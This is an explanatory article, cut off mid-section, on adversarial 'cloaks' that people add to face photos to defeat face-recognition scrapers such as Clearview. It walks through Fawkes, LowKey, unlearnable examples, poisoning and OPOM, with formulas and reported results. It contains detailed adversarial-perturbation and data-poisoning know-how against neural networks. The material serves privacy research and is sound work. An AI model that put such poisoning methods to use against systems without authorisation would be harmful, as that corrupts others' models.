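# Personal adversarial cloaks against face-recognition training, and why each person needs a new one

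## What is a face cloak, and at which point does it act?

A face cloak is a small change that someone makes to the pixels of a face photo before posting it, so that a face-recognition system built from the photo fails to recognise the person. The photo should look much the same to a human viewer. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and a program that computes these changes. Researchers had already known for years that tiny pixel changes can make a neural network fail, and cloaks use this weakness to protect people. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that picture owners use to cause such failures on purpose.

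### Who collects faces

The best-documented collector is Clearview AI, a US company that sells face search to police and security agencies. In 2020 it had more than 3 billion photos. A UK court ruling, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), puts the number in the tens of billions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* quotes a US contract from September 2025 that promises "50+ billion facial images". A US border agency's contract from February 2026 gives a figure of more than 60 billion, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. An undated company profile, Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, gives 70 billion. The later figures probably all come from Clearview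 itself, and they count images, not people.

PimEyes is a search engine where anyone can upload a photo of a face and get back web pages that show it. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, said in Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025) that its index holds 3.5 billion entries. He also said that these entries describe shapes, colours and contrast, and that PimEyes does no biometric matching. This seems to conflict with the company's front page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, which advertises "advanced face recognition technology". If Gobronidze is right, a cloak that works against face-recognition networks may do nothing against PimEyes.

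The law has not settled the matter. The UK data regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. The Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that UK law reaches the company, and that December it let Clearview take the question to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview was still fighting the fine in October 2026 and argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The EU has banned certain biometric face databases for more than a year, yet PimEyes continues to operate (Koever, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, 2026).

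### From a posted photo to a match

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copies the photo. Clearview also keeps the page address and the profile name, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner’s Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025). A face detector then finds the face, and software crops it and usually straightens and resizes it. The crop goes into a feature extractor, a neural network that turns a face photo into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A good extractor puts the vectors of one person's photos close together. The operator stores the vector in a gallery, the collection of labelled photos that the system compares new ones with.

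Later a user of the system uploads a query photo, the face to identify. It goes through the same detector, crop and extractor, and the system looks for the gallery vectors nearest to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, write this search as

$$\mathrm{SEARCH}(x_q) = \mathrm{Top}_K\big[\,\mathrm{sim}(F(x_q), F(x))\,\big]$$

where $F$ is the extractor, $x_q$ the query photo, $x$ runs over the gallery, and the system returns the $K$ most similar entries. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions.

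Real feature vectors often have 512 numbers. Suppose an extractor gave only two, so that each photo could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The arrow for Ana's gallery photo points at 20 degrees, Ben's at 80 and Cleo's at 170. A street camera photographs Ana, and the new photo's arrow points at 25 degrees. Its similarity is almost 1 to Ana's photo, 0.57 to Ben's and −0.82 to Cleo's, so the system returns Ana.

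Now suppose Ana cloaks the gallery photo before posting it, which turns its arrow to 160 degrees. The camera's photo is uncloaked and still points at 25 degrees. Its similarity to the photo labelled "Ana" drops to −0.71, so Ben's 0.57 is now the highest score and the system returns Ben. The cloak wasn't designed to produce a match with Ben, who is just the nearest person remaining.

If Ben is removed from the gallery, the protection disappears, because Ana's score of −0.71 is still higher than Cleo's −0.82 (unless the operator has set a minimum similarity for a match). A similar effect occurs with real photos. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers on cloaked photos, on top of a finished extractor, and tested them on uncloaked ones. The cloak worked 68 percent of the time with two people in the system and over 99 percent of the time with more than six. A gallery as large as Clearview's has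 many people who could fill Ben's role.

### What the scraper does with the photo

In this field, a "trainer" is anyone who collects photos and builds a recognition system from them without consent, although much of this work involves little training.

They can use the photo to train an extractor from scratch. The network starts with random weights, which are its internal settings, and the trainer adjusts them using many labelled faces until the network produces similar outputs for photos of the same person. One of the collections Shan and colleagues used, WebFace, has 475,137 photos of 10,575 people. That averages about 45 photos per person, or roughly one in ten thousand of the total, so one person's cloaked photos will have little effect on the network as a whole. At most, they distort what it learns about that person's face.

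Alternatively, the trainer can build on a finished extractor. One way is to fit a classifier, a small extra layer that learns to map feature vectors to names while the extractor stays unchanged. Shan and colleagues needed only 5,850 photos of 65 people to train one. Another way is to fill a gallery, which requires no training. The system computes each vector once and stores it.

Finally, the photo can serve as a query. A street camera's picture of Ana has no cloak, but a picture someone downloads from Ana's profile may well have one. Wang and colleagues point out that cloaking a query can backfire. Older cloaks push all of a person's photos into the same wrong region, so a cloaked query easily finds the cloaked gallery photos. In the toy example, a second cloaked photo of Ana at 158 degrees would match the one at 160 almost perfectly.

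The literature uses "training" for building an extractor, fitting a classifier and often filling a gallery. When Shan and colleagues tested their cloaks on Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, they uploaded 50 photos of a co-author to each service's database and then queried it with 32 uncloaked ones. They call the 50 photos "training" images and present their method as a way to disrupt training, although nothing in the procedure requires the service to change its extractor. Zhang and colleagues class the same method as a filter against recognition, and count unlearnable examples as the defence against training. Unlearnable examples are photos with added pixel noise that reveals the training label, so that a model learns the noise instead of the face. Either label is defensible for a cloak that ends up in a gallery, so it is more useful to check whether the cloaked photos in an experiment changed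 the extractor's weights.

Large face-recognition systems mostly don't train on the photos they collect. The Upper Tribunal describes Clearview's routine as collecting an image, assigning it facial vectors, storing it and searching for similar vectors on request. This builds and searches a gallery of faces without retraining the network, which would be impractical for every new face. Wang and colleagues assume that smaller operators also use pre-trained extractors, since good ones are free to download and cloud services such as Microsoft's now require manual approval. That is plausible, but it is an argument from convenience, not a survey of what operators do. Each of those extractors still had to be trained once on people's photos.

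### How small a change, and computed on what

A cloak is an adversarial perturbation: a change to an input, too faint for people to notice or mind, which someone has computed so as to make a neural network's output go wrong. The computation uses the network itself. For every pixel, calculus gives the direction in which the feature vector would move if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program nudges all the pixels so that these small movements add up, checks the result, and repeats. Random noise of the same strength achieves far less, because its effects on the vector largely cancel. In the notation of Shan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the ideal cloak $\delta$ for a photo $x$ solves

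$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < \rho$$

where $\Phi$ is the extractor and $\rho$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the cloak may change the photo.

Researchers measure that budget in two ways. The simpler measure is the maximum change to any one pixel. Brightness in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, and a typical limit is 8 of those steps. Wang and colleagues allow 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16 steps. The other measure, structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), compares the two versions of a photo window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 0 if they are identical. Shan and colleagues set the limit at 0.007. Wang and colleagues combine their pixel limit with a penalty that starts when the average DSSIM passes 0.025, about three and a half times the limit Shan and colleagues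 use.

A pixel limit can't be converted into a limit on structural dissimilarity. A pixel limit lets every pixel in the picture change by the full amount, whereas structural dissimilarity lets a few pixels change a lot if the local pattern survives. Even when using the trainer's own extractor, Shan and colleagues reached complete protection only above a budget of 0.005, so a reader can learn very little from a success rate reported without its budget.

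The person making a cloak usually doesn't have the trainer's extractor, so they compute the cloak on a stand-in, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against extractors it wasn't computed on. It may transfer because networks that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses. But Shan and colleagues found that cloaks computed on one ordinary extractor moved the vectors only slightly in another with a different design and different training photos. Wang and colleagues compute their cloaks on nine public extractors together and test them on a tenth. An experiment that uses the same network as both surrogate and trainer's extractor shows the best case, which someone posting a holiday photo usually can't count on.

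### One photo, one person or everybody

Cloaks also differ in how many photos one pattern covers. A per-photo cloak, the kind Fawkes makes, has to be computed separately for each picture. A personal cloak is one pattern for all of a person's photos, including those not yet taken. OPOM, a method from 2022, makes personal cloaks, as does Protego, which stores the pattern as a flat map of the face and bends it to fit the pose in each picture. A universal cloak is one pattern meant for everyone's photos, so a phone app could include it ready-made.

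All three kinds of cloak can use the objective above. For a personal cloak, the program looks for the single $\delta$ that does best on average over a sample of one person's photos, and for a universal cloak it averages over photos of many people. On a given surrogate and with a given budget, the best possible personal cloak can't do worse on that person's sample than the best universal one, because the universal pattern is also a candidate for the personal cloak. By the same reasoning, the best per-photo cloaks can't do worse than the personal one. This guarantee covers only the photos and the extractor used in the computation. The order could be different on next year's photos or the trainer's network, and we can only find out by experiment.

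### What counts as protection

Four measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Better protection is |
|---|---|---|
| Protection rate on clean photos | Uncloaked photos of the person that a system built from cloaked ones fails to identify | higher |
| Top-1 or top-5 failure | Queries for which the person is missing from the first place, or from the first five | higher |
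| Retrieval recall | The person's gallery photos that a search brings back | lower |
| Trainer's test accuracy | Clean test photos that the trained model labels correctly | lower |

Keeping a person out of the top five results is harder than keeping them out of first place. If Ana comes third, the cloak passes the top-1 test but fails the top-5 test, and an investigator who scrolls down will still find the photo.

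Wang and colleagues tested Protego cloaks using 20 celebrities as users. One of them, the actor Bradley Cooper, has 92 photos in a gallery that also holds 40,679 photos of people outside the group of 20. For each of 23 query photos, the system returns the 92 most similar entries, and recall is the share of those entries that show Cooper. Without cloaks, recall averaged 71.68 percent across all 20 users on the extractor used for the main test. It fell to at most 1.05 percent when only the queries or only the users' gallery photos were cloaked, and to 18.09 percent when both were. These results show protection against matching by an already trained extractor; the experiment did not train a recognition model on the cloaked photos.

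For someone with 92 photos in the gallery, a recall of 18 percent still means about 17 correct hits, and one hit with a profile name attached is enough to identify them. Low recall therefore doesn't guarantee a high top-1 failure rate. Recall without any cloak also ranged from 49 to 97 percent across the ten public extractors in the same study, so a drop to 20 percent shows a stronger effect when recall started near 97 percent than when it started near 49.

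The trainer's test accuracy is a suitable measure when everyone's photos carry noise and the whole model is supposed to fail, but it barely changes when the model fails on only one person. If a model that knows 10,575 faces misidentified one of them, Ana, in every photo, its overall accuracy would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Shan and colleagues therefore report the error rate for the cloaked person separately from the accuracy for everyone else.

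## How does training on cloaked photos make a model fail?

A cloak can make a recognition system fail for one person in two ways. Fawkes shifts the feature vectors of her photos, so the system stores her name with features that aren't hers. Unlearnable examples add a pattern that a network learns more easily than a face, so the network links her name to the pattern. Shifted features can cause errors even if the feature extractor is already trained, but an added pattern only has an effect while the network's weights are still changing.

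### How Fawkes computes a cloak

For Shan and colleagues, the ideal cloak moves a photo's feature vector as far as possible within the budget. But a search for maximum distance has no specific point to move towards, and it can end at an extreme vector that a trainer would easily spot as an anomaly. Their program, Fawkes, therefore picks another person, the target, and moves the user's vectors towards the target's.

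To choose a target for a user, say Alice, the program draws K people at random from a public collection of labelled faces. It runs their photos through the surrogate extractor and averages each person's feature vectors into a centre, $C_k$. Then it applies a max-min rule:

$$T=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \min_{x\in X_U}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x),\,C_k\big)$$

Here $X_U$ is the set of Alice's photos, $\Phi$ is the extractor, and Dist is the ordinary straight-line distance. For each candidate, the program finds the distance to the closest photo of Alice, then picks the candidate for whom that distance is largest.

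Suppose Alice has three photos. Dan's centre is at distances of 9, 8 and 2 from them, and Eve's is at 6, 5 and 5. Dan is farther away on average, but the rule picks Eve because her smallest distance is 5 and Dan's is 2. If Dan were the target, the photo at distance 2 would hardly move, and the trainer would still have one usable picture of Alice.

Fawkes then goes through Alice's photos one at a time. It pairs each photo $x$ with a randomly drawn photo $x_T$ of the target and searches for the cloak $\delta$ that solves

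$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\max\big(|\delta|-\rho,\ 0\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the features of the cloaked photo approach those of the target photo. The second term penalizes visible change. It is zero while the structural dissimilarity $|\delta|$ is within the budget $\rho$ of 0.007, and beyond that it grows at a rate set by the constant $\lambda$. In their experiments, Shan and colleagues ran this search for 1,000 steps per photo.

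Each of Alice's fifty holiday photos gets a different cloak, computed to make that photo's features more like those of a photo of the same stranger. The procedure doesn't ensure that a cloak made for one photo will work on another. Shan and colleagues consider the variety an advantage because it makes the cloaks harder for a trainer to detect and remove.

### Why the system returns Bob

Suppose again that an extractor gives only two numbers per photo, this time treated as coordinates on a map. Alice's uncloaked photos lie at (0, 0), but the trainer has only her cloaked ones, which lie at (4, 4). Bob doesn't use a cloak, and his photos lie at (1, 0). A street camera then takes an uncloaked photo of Alice. Its distance to Bob's photos is 1, and its distance to the photos labelled "Alice" is √32, or about 5.7, so the system identifies her as Bob.

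The trainer may not notice anything wrong. If they hold back a few of the scraped photos of Alice as a test, those photos are cloaked too, so they land near (4, 4) and the model correctly identifies them as Alice. The model would also misidentify a stranger as Alice if the stranger's real face lies near (4, 4).

If Bob is removed and the nearest other person is Carol, at (−5, −5), Alice's clean photo is about 7.1 from Carol and 5.7 from the cloaked photos. The system therefore returns Alice, because even a poor match is the best available. Real photos scatter a little, however. A clean picture of Alice that lands at (−0.6, −0.6) is 6.5 from her cloaked photos and 6.2 from Carol, so the system returns Carol. With only two people on the map, the cloak protects only some of Alice's pictures.

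This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that protection was partial with two people in the trainer's system and nearly complete with more than six. The target doesn't have to be one of the people in the system, and the researchers made sure that it never was in their experiments.

On the map, with Bob at distance 1, a move to (0.8, 0.8) would be enough, so (4, 4) leaves a wide margin. Shan and colleagues found that smaller shifts also worked in practice. In one test, they stopped the search when a photo had covered four fifths of the distance to its target. In another, they chose targets at average instead of maximum distance. Both changes were meant to make cloaks harder to detect, and protection stayed at 100 percent each time. The max-min rule is probably a way to gain margin, at least when user and trainer have the same extractor.

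### Results on the same extractor

For that case, Shan and colleagues trained four extractors, one for each combination of two large face collections and two network designs. They picked one person at a time from smaller collections of public figures, cloaked that person's photos using one of the extractors, and then fitted a classifier on top of the same extractor, as a trainer would. With a budget of 0.007, the classifier misidentified the person in every clean test photo, on all four extractors. The same kind of classifier trained on uncloaked photos labelled 90 to 96 percent of test photos correctly. The experiment shows protection against a classifier fitted to a finished extractor whose weights do not change.

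An outside test had more mixed results. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) used a system that returned the name on the nearest gallery photo instead of fitting a classifier. They consider this closer to how large systems work. They ran the test with each of 20 people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos, as the user. One extractor, trained on WebFace, is the surrogate used by the first public release of Fawkes. Against this extractor, that release, a later release of Fawkes, and LowKey (described in the next part) had protection rates between 55 and 77 percent. Without any cloak, the system failed 8 percent of the time. The later release of Fawkes reached 100 percent protection against its own surrogate.

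Even the right extractor doesn't guarantee complete protection. The matching rule may be part of the reason. A nearest-photo search can identify Alice from one badly cloaked picture whose features are close to those of her real face, while a fitted classifier draws its boundaries from all her pictures.

### LowKey has no target

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) designed *LowKey* for gallery matching. They objected that Fawkes is designed for systems that train on each person's photos, while high-performance systems use a large extractor that has already been trained. They also criticised the Fawkes tests for using small galleries and counting only the top match, since police often look through a list of candidates.

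LowKey drops the target person and pushes each photo away from its own original features. Up to a scaling factor, it solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\big\|^2+\big\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\big\|^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original photo, $x'$ the cloaked one and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are four surrogate extractors. $A$ stands for the usual face detection, cropping, straightening and resizing. $G$ is a blur. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using a network trained on ordinary images, and $\alpha$ sets how much visible change counts against the cloak.

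Increasing the first squared distance moves the cloaked photo's features away from the original's. Increasing the second does the same for a blurred copy of the cloaked photo. Blurring would remove a cloak made only of fine grain, so the search has to find smoother changes. Because the formula includes $A$, the program computes the cloak for the cropped and resized face, which is what an extractor normally receives.

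LowKey searches for 50 steps with no fixed limit on how much it changes a photo. The amount of change varies from photo to photo, so its changes are not necessarily as faint as those Fawkes makes with a budget of 0.007. Cherepanova and colleagues ran Fawkes at its strongest setting and found both tools' changes noticeable. Fawkes drew lines on noses and moustache-like marks, and LowKey left spots and altered skin texture. Shan and colleagues describe their own Fawkes cloaks at 0.007 as barely detectable.

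In their main test, Cherepanova and colleagues used the 530 people in FaceScrub plus a million photos of others as distractors. They cloaked all the gallery photos of 100 randomly chosen people and used a tenth of each person's pictures as clean queries. Without cloaks, the right person appeared among the 50 nearest photos for about 97 percent of queries. When the surrogate used to compute the cloaks was also the trainer's extractor, that figure fell below 1 percent for each of the eight extractors they tried. When they computed each cloak on four surrogates together, the figure was 0.6 to 5.5 percent on those same four. Such a cloak has to work against all four at once, so it does slightly worse on most of them, but it has a better chance of working on other extractors. The experiment tested matching and did not change any extractor's weights.

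### Noise that is easier to learn than a face

Fawkes and LowKey both alter a photo so that an extractor computes the wrong features for it. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tried the opposite approach, making photos too easy for a model to fit.

For each training photo, a face-recognition network outputs a probability for every name on its list. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct name, and training changes the network's weights to reduce it. If the correct name is "Alice" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and training corrects the score for "Alice" in proportion to the 0.8 shortfall from 1. If the probability is already 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the correction is eighty times smaller, so the network learns almost nothing from the photo.

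Huang and colleagues add noise that produces this near certainty artificially. They call it error-minimising noise, and it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ a surrogate network with weights $\theta$, $y_i$ the correct label of photo $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ the most that any pixel may change, usually 8 of 255 brightness steps. Both minimisations reduce the same loss. The inner one changes pixels and the outer one changes the surrogate's weights.

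In practice the program alternates between them. It starts with an untrained surrogate and trains it briefly on the noisy photos. Then it updates each photo's noise with small steps of the form

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. The program moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts off any change beyond the limit. The program then trains the surrogate a little more and repeats the process until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the noisy photos. The training phases have to be short because otherwise the surrogate would presumably learn the real content of the photos, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

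The noise can be set per photo or per class. Noise per photo gives each photo its own pattern, so photo $x_i$ becomes $x_i+\delta_i$. Noise per class adds the same pattern to every photo with the same label $y_i$, so $x_i$ becomes $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$. In face recognition each label is a person, so noise per class gives each person one pattern, which serves as a personal cloak.

Noise made for each photo and noise made for each class both work when the whole training set carries noise. Huang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as birds and ships. A network trained from scratch on clean pictures labelled about 95 percent of clean test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.9 percent with per-photo noise and 16.4 percent with per-class noise. Random guessing would give 10 percent.

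Per-class noise puts the same pattern in every photo of Alice and in nobody else's, while her pose, lighting and haircut vary from picture to picture. The network can therefore get the training labels right from the pattern alone. A street camera's photo of her doesn't contain the pattern, so what the network has learned about "Alice" doesn't apply to it.

The pattern doesn't need much design, because its link to the label matters most. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed random pattern for each class also ruins accuracy, although a trainer can get around it by stopping early, after about 15 passes through the data. Random noise that differs from photo to photo does very little. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), a similar network trained on pictures with such noise still reached 90.5 percent accuracy, against 94.6 percent when trained on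 clean pictures.

Noise made separately for each photo is harder to explain, because every picture has a different pattern. Huang and colleagues thought that this noise had no explicit link to the label and worked only by making the loss small. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* by fitting a linear model, which only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the label from the noise alone. It got 100 percent of the training labels right, while the same kind of model got 49.9 percent on the clean pictures. The patterns for one class therefore share a feature simple enough for a weighted sum to detect, even though they differ from each other.

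Yu and colleagues then generated simple class-linked noise without a surrogate. It was about as effective as the optimised kinds and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still uses this idea, constructing its noise with only linear classifiers.

The shortcut account is incomplete. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found a kind of noise that works without being linearly separable. A more worrying result for anyone who wants protection is that networks trained on such data do learn useful features, and giving these features new weights can restore high test accuracy. A low accuracy score therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned nothing about the pictures.

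### Fifty protected people among 10,575

Adding noise to one category of photos can make that category unlearnable even if the others are left clean. This matters because a person who adds noise to their own photos can't count on everyone else doing the same. Huang and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise only to the birds. The trained network misclassified almost all clean birds when the training birds shared one noise pattern, and somewhat fewer when each photo had its own. Its results on the other nine categories hardly changed.

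They then tested the method on faces, choosing 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace at random to protect and leaving everyone else's photos clean. They computed the noise with a small network and photos of 100 people from another dataset, CelebA, because they assumed a user would have some face photos but not the trainer's full dataset. They trained a larger network with a different design on 80 percent of each person's photos and tested it on clean photos from the remaining 20 percent. It recognised 86 percent of the photos of unprotected people and 16 percent of the photos of the 50 protected people. This counts as protection against training because the noisy photos helped set the weights of the whole network.

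The drop to 16 percent accuracy is large, but the model still names about one clean photo in six correctly, which is far above chance with 10,575 names to choose from. If errors on different photos were independent, which they surely aren't entirely, the model would correctly identify a person in at least one of ten photos about 83 percent of the time.

In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues also removed the names and used the trained network as a feature extractor, to decide whether two clean photos show the same person. It still did this well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for the others, which limits the claim further. They argue that the clean majority is enough to teach a network what distinguishes faces in general, and note that about 2,600 people are enough to train a good extractor.

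The extractor failed only when all of WebFace carried noise. Its area under the ROC curve then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. This is the chance that a random pair of photos of one person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of photos of two people, so 0.5 is guessing. Fifty people can therefore spoil their own entries in a list of names, but they can't keep the trainer from getting an extractor that works on them. The trainer could then start a gallery with a clean photo of each person.

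*Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) repeated the basic effect with separate noise for each photo. A network was trained from scratch on whole photos of 50 people, all of them protected. Its accuracy on clean photos was 7.4 percent, compared with 70.0 percent when it was trained without the noise and 2 percent for guessing. The protection largely disappears if the trainer crops and resizes the faces.

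### Learning the wrong person's features

Fowl and colleagues returned to ordinary adversarial examples, the kind that raise the loss, and used them as training data. They train a network on clean data, freeze it and call it the crafting model. Then they change each picture until the crafting model gives it a wrong label, and publish it with the right one. In the version they used on faces, every class gets a fixed wrong class to imitate:

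$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta^*),\ g(y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights, and $g$ maps each label to a different one, for instance "dog" to "cat". The computation takes 250 small steps and keeps to the same pixel limit.

Fowl and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with noise that raises a network's loss. A new network trained on them reached only 6.25 percent accuracy, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues had reported that such noise, computed separately for each photo, can't stop a network from learning. They computed their noise with 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues used a longer search, which is one likely reason for the different outcome, and also randomly varied the pictures during the computation.

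Accuracy below chance suggests that the network has learned something real and attached it to the wrong label. Fowl and colleagues found that the new network labeled 99.99 percent of the poisoned training pictures correctly, but only 6 percent of their clean originals. When they trained a network on dog pictures altered so that the crafting model classified them as cats, it later classified clean pictures of cats as dogs. When they gave each poisoned picture the label the crafting model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 percent. The faint changes contain usable features of the imitated class that a human viewer doesn't notice.

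Fowl and colleagues tested faces in the same setting as Huang and colleagues, using WebFace and protecting only a minority of the people. Accuracy on the protected people's clean photos was 8 percent, compared with 16 percent for unlearnable examples. Part of this advantage may come from a better starting point, because Fowl and colleagues crafted their changes with a network already trained on WebFace, the trainer's own collection, while the error-minimising noise in the unlearnable examples came from a small network and 100 people from outside that collection.

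Like Fawkes, these poisons give Alice's photos a target person's features but leave her name on them. Shan and colleagues also trained a network from scratch with one person's photos cloaked, and it misidentified that person every time. A plausible reason, as with the dogs and cats, is that a new network can learn the target's features under Alice's name, even though it never contained the extractor that Fawkes used to make the cloaks.

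### What the trainer has to do for a cloak to work

A Fawkes or LowKey cloak needs its shift to carry over to the trainer's extractor. On the map with Bob at (1, 0), the full shift to (4, 4) is more than enough. If a fifth of it carries over to another extractor, Alice's cloaked photos land at (0.8, 0.8), still farther from her real face than Bob is, and the cloak works. If only a tenth carries over, they land at (0.4, 0.4), about 0.57 away, and the system recognises her. So protection can hold as transfer gets worse, then fail quite suddenly.

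Error-minimising noise instead requires the trainer's network to learn from the noisy photos, preferably without any earlier training. Huang et al. and Oh et al. started their experiments from random weights, but *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) argues that real trainers typically start from pretrained ones.

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained all its weights on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimising noise. It reached 61.8 percent accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 84.1 percent when the training pictures were clean. The same design trained from scratch on the noisy pictures had stayed near 20 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the noise made almost no difference to the pretrained network, which reached 55.5 percent with it and 55.7 percent without it. When the researchers progressively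 replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, the noise's protection gradually returned. A network that already has good features for a picture can connect them to the label right away, so the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn.

Li and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to compute one pattern per class on a pretrained surrogate and train it to override the picture's content. For example, adding the "ship" pattern to a picture of a bird must make the surrogate classify it as a ship. With these patterns, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.4 percent despite the pretraining. None of these tests used faces, and a fully trained face extractor might be harder to override because it has learned to tell people apart.

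A gallery is the extreme case, because storing a feature vector involves no training loss and no weight updates. The poisons of Fowl and colleagues might still have some effect there, since they shift features much as Fawkes does, but their face experiment only covers training. The objective for error-minimising noise does not move Alice's feature vector away from those of her clean photos, so a company that works the way Clearview does would compute the vector and store it.

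## How can one cloak fit every photo of a person?

Brightening a pixel can move the feature vector of a beach picture one way and that of a passport photo another, because an extractor combines each pixel with its neighbours. Fawkes and LowKey avoid this problem by computing a new cloak for each picture, but a personal cloak has to work on all of Alice's photos, including ones not used to compute it.

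Per-class noise also uses one pattern per person, but it only works on a network that is still being trained. If the feature extractor is already trained, the pattern has to shift the features directly.

In *OPOM* (short for "one person one mask"), Zhong and Deng (2022) showed that such patterns exist. A user supplies up to ten photos, the program computes the pattern once, and the user adds it to every later picture. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps.

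### Describing one person's region

If the extractor had a score for the name "Alice", the program could simply push that score down. But recognition systems mostly use extractors trained on other people, so there is no such score. The program has only the feature vectors of Alice's ten photos, and has to estimate from them which region of feature space is hers. It then looks for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

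$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(\Phi(x_i+\delta),\,H\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 8$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are her photos, $\Phi$ is the surrogate extractor, $H$ is her region, and $D$ is the distance from a vector to the nearest point of the region.

Zhong and Deng compared several ways to define $H$. The simplest uses single points, so the program measures how far each cloaked photo has moved from its uncloaked original and ignores Alice's other pictures. A second way uses the class centre, the average of all her vectors.

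The other two build a region out of mixtures of her vectors:

$$H=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\Phi(x_i)\ :\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i=1,\quad L\le\alpha_i\le U\Big\}$$

With no limits $L$ and $U$ on the weights, this is the affine hull. For two photos it is the endless line through their vectors, and for three it is normally a whole plane. With weights between 0 and 1 it is the convex hull, which for two photos is just the segment between them and for three the triangle. (The class centre fits the same formula, with every weight fixed at $1/n$.)

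The affine hull covers the widest range of images from a few photos, but it includes points so far from any real picture of Alice that they may not represent her. The convex hull contains only blends of the photos given to the program.

### One step of the search

Suppose again that an extractor gives two numbers per photo. Alice supplies two photos, whose uncloaked vectors are (0, 0) and (4, 0). After a few rounds, the current pattern has moved them to (3, 1) and (5, 1). The program now computes how to change one pixel. Brightening it by one step would move the first vector by (0.02, 0.01) and the second by (0.01, −0.03).

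With single points, the program compares the first photo with its own original at (0, 0). Brightening the pixel would add 0.022 to that distance and take 0.014 off the second photo's distance, so the total rises by 0.008 and the program brightens the pixel. But the first photo is moving mostly to the right, towards Alice's other picture at (4, 0). If a gallery holds that picture, the move makes her easier to find.

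With the convex hull, the point of the region nearest to the first photo is (3, 0), so only upward movement counts and brightening the pixel would gain 0.01. The second photo would still lose 0.014. Brightening would therefore lower the total by 0.004, so the program darkens the pixel instead.

| Region | Photo 1 moves away from | Photo 2 moves away from | Effect of brightening on total distance | Program's choice |
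|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single points | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | +0.008 | brighten |
| Class centre | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | +0.021 | brighten |
| Affine hull | (3, 0) | (5, 0) | −0.020 | darken |
| Convex hull | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | −0.004 | darken |

The two hulls give the same result here, but they treat the second photo differently. The affine hull includes (5, 0) as part of Alice, so the program gains nothing by moving that photo further right. The convex hull ends at (4, 0), so moving the photo right does take it away from Alice.

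The program makes this decision for all pixels at once:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-8,\,8]}\big(\delta+\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} J)\big)$$

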